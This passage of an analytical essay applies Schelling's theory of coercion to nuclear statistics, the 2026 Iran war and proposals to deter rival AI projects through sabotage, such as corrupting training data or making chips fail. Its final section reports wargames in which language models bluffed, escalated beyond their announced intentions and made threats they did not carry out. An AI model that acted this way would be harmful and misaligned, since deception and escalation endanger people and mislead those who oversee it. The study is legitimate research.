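Other patterns in the data only partly fit Schelling's account. Threats accompanied by mobilization or another show of force succeeded half the time, compared with only 12.5 per cent of the time for those without one. That agrees with his view that a compeller often has to begin acting to be believed, though governments that mobilize may simply care more about the dispute. He also thought that compellence needs a deadline, yet explicit deadlines were rare. The oddest result is that challengers that spent more on their armed forces than their targets succeeded less often (36.2 per cent of cases) than those that spent less (59.6 per cent).

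Whether a threat worked can depend on how success is defined, as a recent dispute shows. President Trump said that the United States needed to own Greenland and could use force or economic pressure to get it. In September 2026 he signed an agreement with Denmark and Greenland that lets the United States enlarge its military presence there. *Does Coercion Work as a Tool of Statecraft?* (Deni 2026) uses the episode to question the common belief that coercing allies does not work. The threat failed to achieve the stated demand for ownership. It looks more successful if Washington really wanted a larger military presence, but an observer who decides afterwards what the goal was can call almost any failure a success.

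The larger problem is selection. A target that can already see what will happen may give way before anyone makes a demand, leaving no demand to count. Schelling's latent violence should often work this way, as he thought it had in Mexico City. Sechser deliberately excluded implicit demands because a target might fail to meet one simply by misunderstanding it. He thought the omission mattered less for compellence than for deterrence, since it is hard to convey a demand for a specific action by hinting.

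A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a strong state wants something from a weaker one in each of 100 disputes. In 50, the weaker state gives way before any threat. In 20, the strong state expects a refusal and makes no threat. It makes open threats in the other 30 and succeeds in 12. A researcher who counts only open threats would record a success rate of 40 per cent, although the power to hurt produced results in 62 disputes. If only 5 weaker states had given way before any threat and 65 had seemed too stubborn to threaten, the researcher would still record 40 per cent, but the power to hurt would have produced results in only 17 disputes.

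Selection may also explain why strong challengers do badly. If a powerful country's wishes are obvious and its neighbours usually meet them, it will need to make open threats mainly against governments that have already decided to resist. Weak countries may threaten only when they are fairly sure of winning. Sechser's explanation, which may also be true, is that giving in to a powerful state does more harm to a target's reputation and so gives the target a reason to stand firm.

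### Whether nuclear weapons help to compel

The selection problem is worst for nuclear threats, which are the most frightening and which governments rarely make aloud. In Sechser's data, nuclear states threatened countries without nuclear weapons 33 times and succeeded in six, or 18.2 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for all other threats. The challenger plausibly invoked nuclear weapons in only one of the six successes, the Soviet threat against France over Suez in 1956. The sample is so small that two more successes would have raised the rate to 24 per cent.

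Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann developed the argument in *Standoffs*, a chapter of their 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. They examined more than 200 explicit compellent threats and found that nuclear states did no better than others, even with a larger arsenal than their opponent's. They attribute this to a lack of credibility. A government might use nuclear weapons to save itself, but its survival is seldom at stake when it is trying to take something from another state, and using them would harm its own interests enormously. Nuclear weapons can therefore deter without being much help in compelling.

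Matthew Kroenig reached nearly the opposite result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 observations of crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Drawing on Schelling's boat analogy, he argued that both sides in a nuclear crisis raise the risk of a disaster neither wants, and that the side that would suffer less in a nuclear war can bear more risk before backing down.

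The two studies disagree less directly than they seem to, because they count different events. Kroenig included crises only if both sides had nuclear weapons. The 33 threats with the 18.2 per cent success rate were all made against states without nuclear weapons. Kroenig also asked which side achieved its goals, so a state could win by keeping what it had. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted only threats that demanded a change. A nuclear power that deterred a rival could therefore count as a success in Kroenig's data and not appear in theirs.

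Kroenig drew his cases from the International Crisis Behavior project, which was not built to study threats. Sechser found that only 117 of the project's 435 crises between 1918 and 2001 matched any of his own cases, even with a generous rule for matching. The project includes American aid to Greece and Turkey in 1947 and North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950, neither of which involved a coercive demand. Kroenig's 52 observations also come from 26 pairs of opponents, each seen from both sides, so they contain less independent evidence than 52 separate cases would.

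Each choice is reasonable for its own question. Sechser and Fuhrmann's work is the better starting point on whether a nuclear state can extract a concession by demanding it. Kroenig's is more useful on whether a larger arsenal helps once two nuclear states are in a crisis, though 26 pairs are too few to settle the matter. Neither analysis can count the cases in which a nuclear power got what it wanted without having to demand it.

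Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, tried to build selection into the theory. Leaders usually know about each other's arsenals and take them into account when deciding whether to start a crisis, so the arsenals may have little effect on how it ends. When leaders have not taken them into account, a large advantage in the ability to inflict nuclear damage should help the compeller. They put the success rate of nuclear compellence at 30 per cent, which is higher than the strongest sceptics would expect.

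### Whether complying brings safety

All these studies focus on the threat. For decades, researchers neglected assurance, the other half of Schelling's argument. In terms of the earlier arithmetic, they studied p and mostly ignored q, the chance of being hurt even after complying.

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested q with survey experiments. Respondents read about hypothetical disputes in which the researchers varied the characteristics of the country making the threat, then judged whether it would keep its word. Unlike historical data, experiments let researchers choose the cases, and no target can drop out of the sample by giving in early. The experiments support their finding that power strengthens threats but weakens assurances, which may help explain why strong challengers did poorly in Sechser's data. But respondents had nothing at stake, so the experiments are better evidence of how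 people reason than of what governments do.

Reid Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* examines the assurance dilemma in attempts to stop South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran from building nuclear weapons. Moving an army to the border, for example, proves that the coercer can attack, but it also suggests that it has already decided to. The Libyan case makes assurances harder to believe. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his weapons programmes in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels to overthrow him. The NATO governments had new reasons for intervening, but a ruler deciding whether to disarm will care more about what happened to Gaddafi than about those reasons.

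Four nuclear programmes are a small sample, and their governments had other reasons for what they did. But case studies can show what leaders said they feared, which the statistics cannot. Together, the case studies and the experiments support Schelling's claim that an assurance is part of the threat.

### The bombing of Iran in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran while American and Iranian officials were still negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme. The United States had spent the previous two months assembling its largest force in the region since 2003. The first strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba succeeded him. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones and closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

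American demands changed during the war. Washington's initial reasons for the war included preventing an Iranian bomb and changing the regime. Later it concentrated on nuclear limits and reopening the strait, which had been open before the bombing. Iran could negotiate about uranium and ships, but its rulers could not agree to their own removal and expect to be spared. They had other reasons to doubt American promises. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement in 2018 although Iran was complying, and the February attack broke the ceasefire that had ended an earlier round of bombing in June 2025.

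Hy Rothstein's *Does Coercive Bombing Work?* (Hoover Institution, November 2026) explains that coercion attracts governments because it offers the benefits of victory without the losses and expense of winning. Rich democracies that worry about casualties see bombing as an inexpensive way to coerce with limited commitment. The war in Iran was expensive. By November the Defense Department estimated military spending at $48.3 billion, and the closure of the strait had caused the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. Iran could not defeat the American air force, but it could hurt the world economy, so it too had something to withhold or restore in bargaining.

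The bombing also did less to disarm Iran than American officials first said. *Square Peg in a Round Hole* (Secretary of Defense Rock, 2026), a military history newsletter, relays a Washington Post report on a confidential CIA assessment, which found that after weeks of bombing Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles. If the assessment is right, the bombing had made limited progress toward denying Iran the ability to fight.

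The closest thing to a success came on 17 June, when the two governments signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran was to dilute its highly enriched uranium, and the United States waived sanctions and let Iran sell its oil immediately, which AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026) calls a major concession. Both sides lifted their blockades. As in the Cuban case, the target received something for complying, so the result cannot be credited to the bombing alone.

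The memorandum gave them 60 days, which they could extend, to reach a final agreement. The ceasefire collapsed before the 60 days were up, on 8 July, after Iran attacked merchant ships in the strait. In August an Iranian official said the two sides were not discussing an extension, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*. On 17 August Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Threatens to Go On Offensive in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reported another official's statement that Iran's policy would become "fully offensive" because the talks were deadlocked.

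Trump turned down an Iranian offer on the Strait of Hormuz in September but left the negotiating channel open (Edwards, 2026, *Why Trump rejected Iran’s Hormuz deal but kept the negotiating channel open*). On 8 November, days after his party lost control of Congress, he told CNN that new attacks were "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). This was an assurance in Schelling's sense, but a loose one, because Trump neither said how much progress Iran had to make nor promised that there would be no attacks. In early December the two countries still had no final settlement, the crisis in the strait continued, and the United States was leading a campaign to isolate Iran economically.

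Pape, who has become one of the war's best-known critics, argues that strikes rally the target and give it new ways to fight back, so the attacker escalates and ends up weaker each time. Pape (2026), in *Eight for Eight*, lists eight forecasts he made on this basis since June 2025 and says all of them came true. He chose and scored them himself, which makes the record less impressive than it sounds. He also predicted a major American escalation in the two months after the November election, which have not yet ended. Responsible Statecraft, a magazine critical of American military intervention, applied his older finding that bombing seldom compels unless it comes with a threat to take territory. McCallion (2026), in *Time To Abandon Coercion As America’s Default Strategy*, went further and argued against relying on coercion at all.

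Others think the critics decided too soon. A March column, QOSHE's *‘Bombing to Lose’?* (2026), complained that the critics were listing failures within days of the first strikes without explaining what victory would mean. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt (2026), in *Strategic Attack on Iran*, took a middle position, judging airpower "both essential and insufficient".

Much of this disagreement is about which aim to measure. A war to destroy launchers and centrifuges can achieve part of its purpose whatever Iran decides, and later fighting does not undo the damage. Attempts to coerce Iran have had poor results so far. The buildup before the war did not produce an agreement that Washington would accept, and the agreement that followed months of bombing and blockade lasted three weeks. Under Sechser's rules, the demands made before 28 February would probably count as one failed threat, and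 those made during the war would not count at all.

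## How the argument has been applied to AI, 2025 and 2026

### Deterrence by sabotage

Other states targeted Iran's centrifuges because they feared what the centrifuges might eventually produce. Some strategists expect the most advanced AI projects to become targets for the same reason. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state would hold back from a bid for AI dominance because it expected its rivals to sabotage the project. Dan Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

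Their main example of a bid for dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research completely and design their own successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of work would take a year. The recursion might lead to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that controlled such a system might be able to disarm everyone else, and if it lost control, everyone would be in danger, so rivals would have reason to act in either case.

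States would probably begin with espionage and covert sabotage. Hackers or insiders could corrupt the training data, or make chips fail more often than they should. If that was not enough, a state could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step would be physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks and colleagues thought were probably unnecessary. The last would be wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI.

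Hendrycks and colleagues expect restraint because they think sabotage is easy and protection is hard. They write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Burying one could make construction take three to five times as long and push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. A government that understood this would expect to lose its project before finishing it, and would have little reason to start, even without a treaty. They still recommend an understanding that nobody will fortify data centres, modelled on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. They say they are describing a situation that already exists, not calling for attacks. They hope this situation will last only until states can agree on a slower, jointly supervised route to superintelligence.

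### What kind of threat MAIM is

The bibliography of *Superintelligence Strategy* includes a book by Herman Kahn, another nuclear strategist, but nothing by Schelling. Sorting the paper's proposal, MAIM, by Schelling's distinctions is therefore an interpretation. The distinctions help because MAIM combines several kinds of action that succeed or fail for different reasons.

Wrecking a rival's AI project is brute force, because its success doesn't depend on what the rival decides. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. Threatening to wreck a project is deterrence by denial, because it gives a rival reason to think that starting one would be a waste. Threatening power grids or other assets outside AI is deterrence by punishment.

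Hendrycks and colleagues also write that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. This is compellence, because the rival would have to let foreigners into its most valuable laboratories, a new and fairly humiliating step. A demand to stop research already under way is also closer to compellence than the word "deterrence" suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja say most of the leading AI companies are planning for a recursion, so a state that objected might have to make them abandon work they had begun.

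In every version of the argument, a target government that gave up its project would need assurance that its rival had stopped too and that nobody would sabotage its ordinary data centres anyway. If it doubted either, stopping would make it less safe, even if it fully believed the threat.

### Whether a rival could see the line

A month after the proposal appeared, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours stopping the development of superintelligence, tested it against seven conditions for successful deterrence. His essay, *Refining MAIM* (2025), is mostly about the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. A rival has to be able to detect that someone has crossed it, and Abecassis doubts it can.

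AI systems tend to improve at many things together. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably also better at AI research, so a company can approach recursive self-improvement without aiming for it. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they often find ways to get more out of it after training. A foreign government, relying on spies, would know even less. Progress comes in small steps, none of which seems important enough to justify an attack. Waiting for fully automated research would make the threshold for an attack clearer, but it might leave too little time to respond.

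Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, recursive AI self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows exactly how bad the attack would have to be, yet no state has brought down the American power grid.

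This example answers only part of the objection. It is unclear how the United States would respond to a blackout, but everyone would know that one had happened. With AI, the uncertainty is about whether the forbidden act has happened at all. A government might reasonably stay well back from a vague line if it thought its rival could see how close it was, but it might quietly carry on if it thought its rival could not.

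Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power. Both are easier to observe, but drawing the line there would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that drawing the line at a recursion might be too late, and say that better inspections would let states enforce earlier lines.

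### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Denial deters a state only if it expects its project to fail. Abecassis thinks sabotage would usually just slow a project down, because developers watch training closely and can return to an earlier saved version if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In the exercises he had seen, which he admits are a small sample, players representing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly.

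Later research on power supplies gives him some indirect support. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines whether American authorities could shut down a dangerous AI system by cutting its electricity. In two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A hostile state could bomb the generators too, but that would be a much more serious act than disabling a power station with a cyberattack.

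Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government values superintelligence at 100 and would have to spend 10 to pursue it. If sabotage would destroy the project completely, trying is still worthwhile unless the chance of sabotage is above 90 per cent. If sabotage is certain but only delays the project, reducing its value to 30, the government still gains 20. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten further harm worth more than 20. That threat is punishment rather than denial, and Abecassis considers punishment more dangerous because it is more likely to escalate.

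A group of RAND analysts, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, made the related point that a state loses roughly as much by halting its own programme as it would if a rival destroyed it. In the example, stopping saves only the 10 that the government would have spent. This is a serious weakness if denial is the only threat, because the target gains so little by complying.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence. By gradually increasing its sabotage, a state would show how strongly it objected. A rival determined to continue would have to spend money on protection instead of research, which would reveal its intentions. They want to gain some years for states to build something more stable.

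Slowing a rival is a reasonable aim, but sabotage can achieve it by brute force, without changing anyone's mind. As a way of sending messages, the plan resembles the gradual bombing of North Vietnam, and covert sabotage would be even harder to interpret than those early raids. Hendrycks and colleagues count it as an advantage that training runs often fail on their own, since this hides the attacker's work. But a government that blames a software fault won't know that anyone is making a demand, so it is hard to use the same attack both to slow a project secretly and to bargain.

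Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, meaning knowing who carried out an attack. This is true of denial, because a state that expects its project to fail does not need to know who will sabotage it. But a state cannot comply with a demand for inspections unless it knows who is making it and what would make the sabotage stop.

### Using threats to get inspections

MIRI also points out a circularity. States need inspections to know when to carry out a threat, because spying may not be enough, but they are supposed to obtain those inspections by threatening sabotage. If they cannot see whether a rival has crossed the line, the rival has little reason to fear the threat, and so little reason to admit inspectors. The threatening states could avoid this problem by choosing targets that are easier to find, such as data centres with no connection to dangerous research,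 but that would be blackmail on a scale Abecassis calls seemingly unprecedented.

Hendrycks and Khoja address this only indirectly, by describing a sequence in which states rely on espionage and sabotage at first and add verification later. That would work if spies could learn enough to make the first threats believable. Hendrycks and Khoja think spies could, because security at most AI companies is "remarkably lax". The argument weakens as companies improve their security, because states would then have to base their first threats on guesses.

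### Whether anyone would dare to strike

*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, raised some of the same problems in April 2025. Its most distinctive objection is that other threats could deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 American nuclear posture review said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and Chinese leaders might rather risk American dominance later than nuclear war now. This is another credibility problem, because the saboteur has to be willing to suffer retaliation.

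They also question how much either country would have to fear from the other's lead. The United States and China might stay only months apart, China could steal American models, and either might protect its nuclear weapons well enough to retaliate against a superintelligent opponent. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. They expect governments to start treating a bid for superintelligence as something close to an act of war, and sabotage as self-defence. A government that believed its survival was at stake might accept a serious risk of retaliation. But with a vague red line, it might not come to believe this in time.

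Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mostly side with the doubters. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. The exception they make is if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed, when a government might take the kind of risk Kennedy took over Cuba. They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, and fear that American talk of a race could push it into one. If they are right, threatening China to deter a superintelligence project could make it more likely to start one.

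*AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends that the United States commit to specific responses, such as sanctions, if a foreign state steals American AI models or attacks American data centres. The government would keep the detailed policy mostly secret and publish a shorter, vaguer version. This is ordinary deterrence by punishment, but it conflicts with MAIM. Theft and covert sabotage are among MAIM's first steps, so if the United States deterred them, it would remove the vulnerability that is supposed to keep both sides restrained.

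Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, suggests that states publicly agree to impose on anyone who breaks an AI agreement a punishment that outweighs the value of the breach. However, a state with superintelligence might be too powerful to punish. Manheim answers partly that a future superintelligence would learn from the agreement how to remedy the breach that created it. In that case, the credibility of the threat would depend on the behavior of an AI that does not yet exist.

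Writers on AI, like researchers on states, have studied assurances less than threats. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that an American lead in AI might make other governments fear a permanent loss of sovereignty so much that they would risk nuclear war to prevent it. A promise not to abuse the lead could reduce this fear, but Hendrycks and Khoja note that such a promise would not reassure Russia. Superintelligence might make a state so powerful that nobody could hold it to its word, which is an extreme form of the problem that Cebul and colleagues found in their experiments. To be believable, a promise would therefore have to limit what the state could build, and take effect before the state built it.

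### The Nobel lecture

Advocates of restraint over AI have also used Schelling for the opposite purpose. In his 2005 Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, he noted that nobody had used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki. He gave much of the credit to a shared convention that nuclear weapons were different from all others, which had survived even when using them might have brought a military advantage. Advocates argue that if rivals could leave such weapons unused for sixty years, they might also hold back from dangerous AI. The lecture is good evidence that restraint can last without a world government to enforce it. But the convention forbids using the weapons, and states went on building them in the thousands. A nuclear explosion is also hard to confuse with anything else, whereas a bid for superintelligence may look like normal business until late. The sixty years without nuclear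 use may also owe something to luck.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have also begun to study how AI systems behave when they make threats. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

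On every turn a model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Because the announcement was separate from the action, Payne could see when a model was bluffing. At low levels of conflict Claude did roughly what it had announced 84 per cent of the time, but at higher levels it usually went further than it had announced.

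Nuclear threats usually did not make an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to attacks, and after 18 per cent of those at or above the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons. (An appendix gives the second figure as 14 per cent, or 4 cases out of 28.) Some models reduced the violence, but none chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

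These results are weak evidence against Schelling's version of coercion, because both sides moved at the same time and neither saw the other's announcement until the following turn. A model could not make a threat, wait for an answer and then decide whether to act. Most of the 268 actions were also not conditional threats in Schelling's sense, since an opponent cannot learn from a nuclear strike on an army alone what it must do to prevent another.

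Payne tests the argument more closely in his appendix, where he counts 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27 per cent of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them, so the figure mainly reflects one model whose threats had lost credibility with its opponents. This is consistent with Schelling's argument that a threat must be credible to work.

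The rules also left little room for assurance. The side that escalated further gained territory, so restraint put a side at an immediate disadvantage whatever its opponent intended. A game could end in conquest, surrender, mutual destruction or when time ran out, but not in a negotiated settlement. In some scenarios, the models were told that defeat would mean the destruction of their regime. They therefore had almost no way to comply that was better than suffering the threatened harm. Payne concludes that nuclear use worked as compellence because it gained territory without making opponents retreat. In Schelling's terms, taking ground without the opponent's consent is closer to brute force than to compellence.

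Payne also found that GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, despite having more nuclear power than its rivals, because they did not expect it to use that power. In games with a deadline, which also used different crisis scenarios, it became far more aggressive and won 75 per cent of the time. Payne links this to Schelling's distinction between the "power to hurt" and the "power to destroy", which he takes to mean the difference between being willing to use weapons and merely having them. The opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, however, contrasts the power to hurt with brute force. The result does fit Schelling's argument well if it is described as a matter of credibility.

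The political scientists Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object to treating such games as evidence about human crises. They argue that wargames are useful because they show how people reason under pressure, whereas a game between language models shows only how the models behave. They add that models learn from writing on nuclear strategy that covers threats and resolve much more than backing down, and they name Schelling among its standard authors. Models that are trained on Schelling's work and reason like him do not independently confirm his theory. Payne agrees that the study concerns "machine psychology", but he hopes such simulations can help to explore human crises once researchers know where models and people differ.

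Even as evidence about AI, the results apply to the particular models Payne tested. He expected newer models to replace them, and by December 2026 all three companies had released successors, which may handle threats quite differently. GPT-5.2 itself behaved very differently from one set of games to the other, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios.
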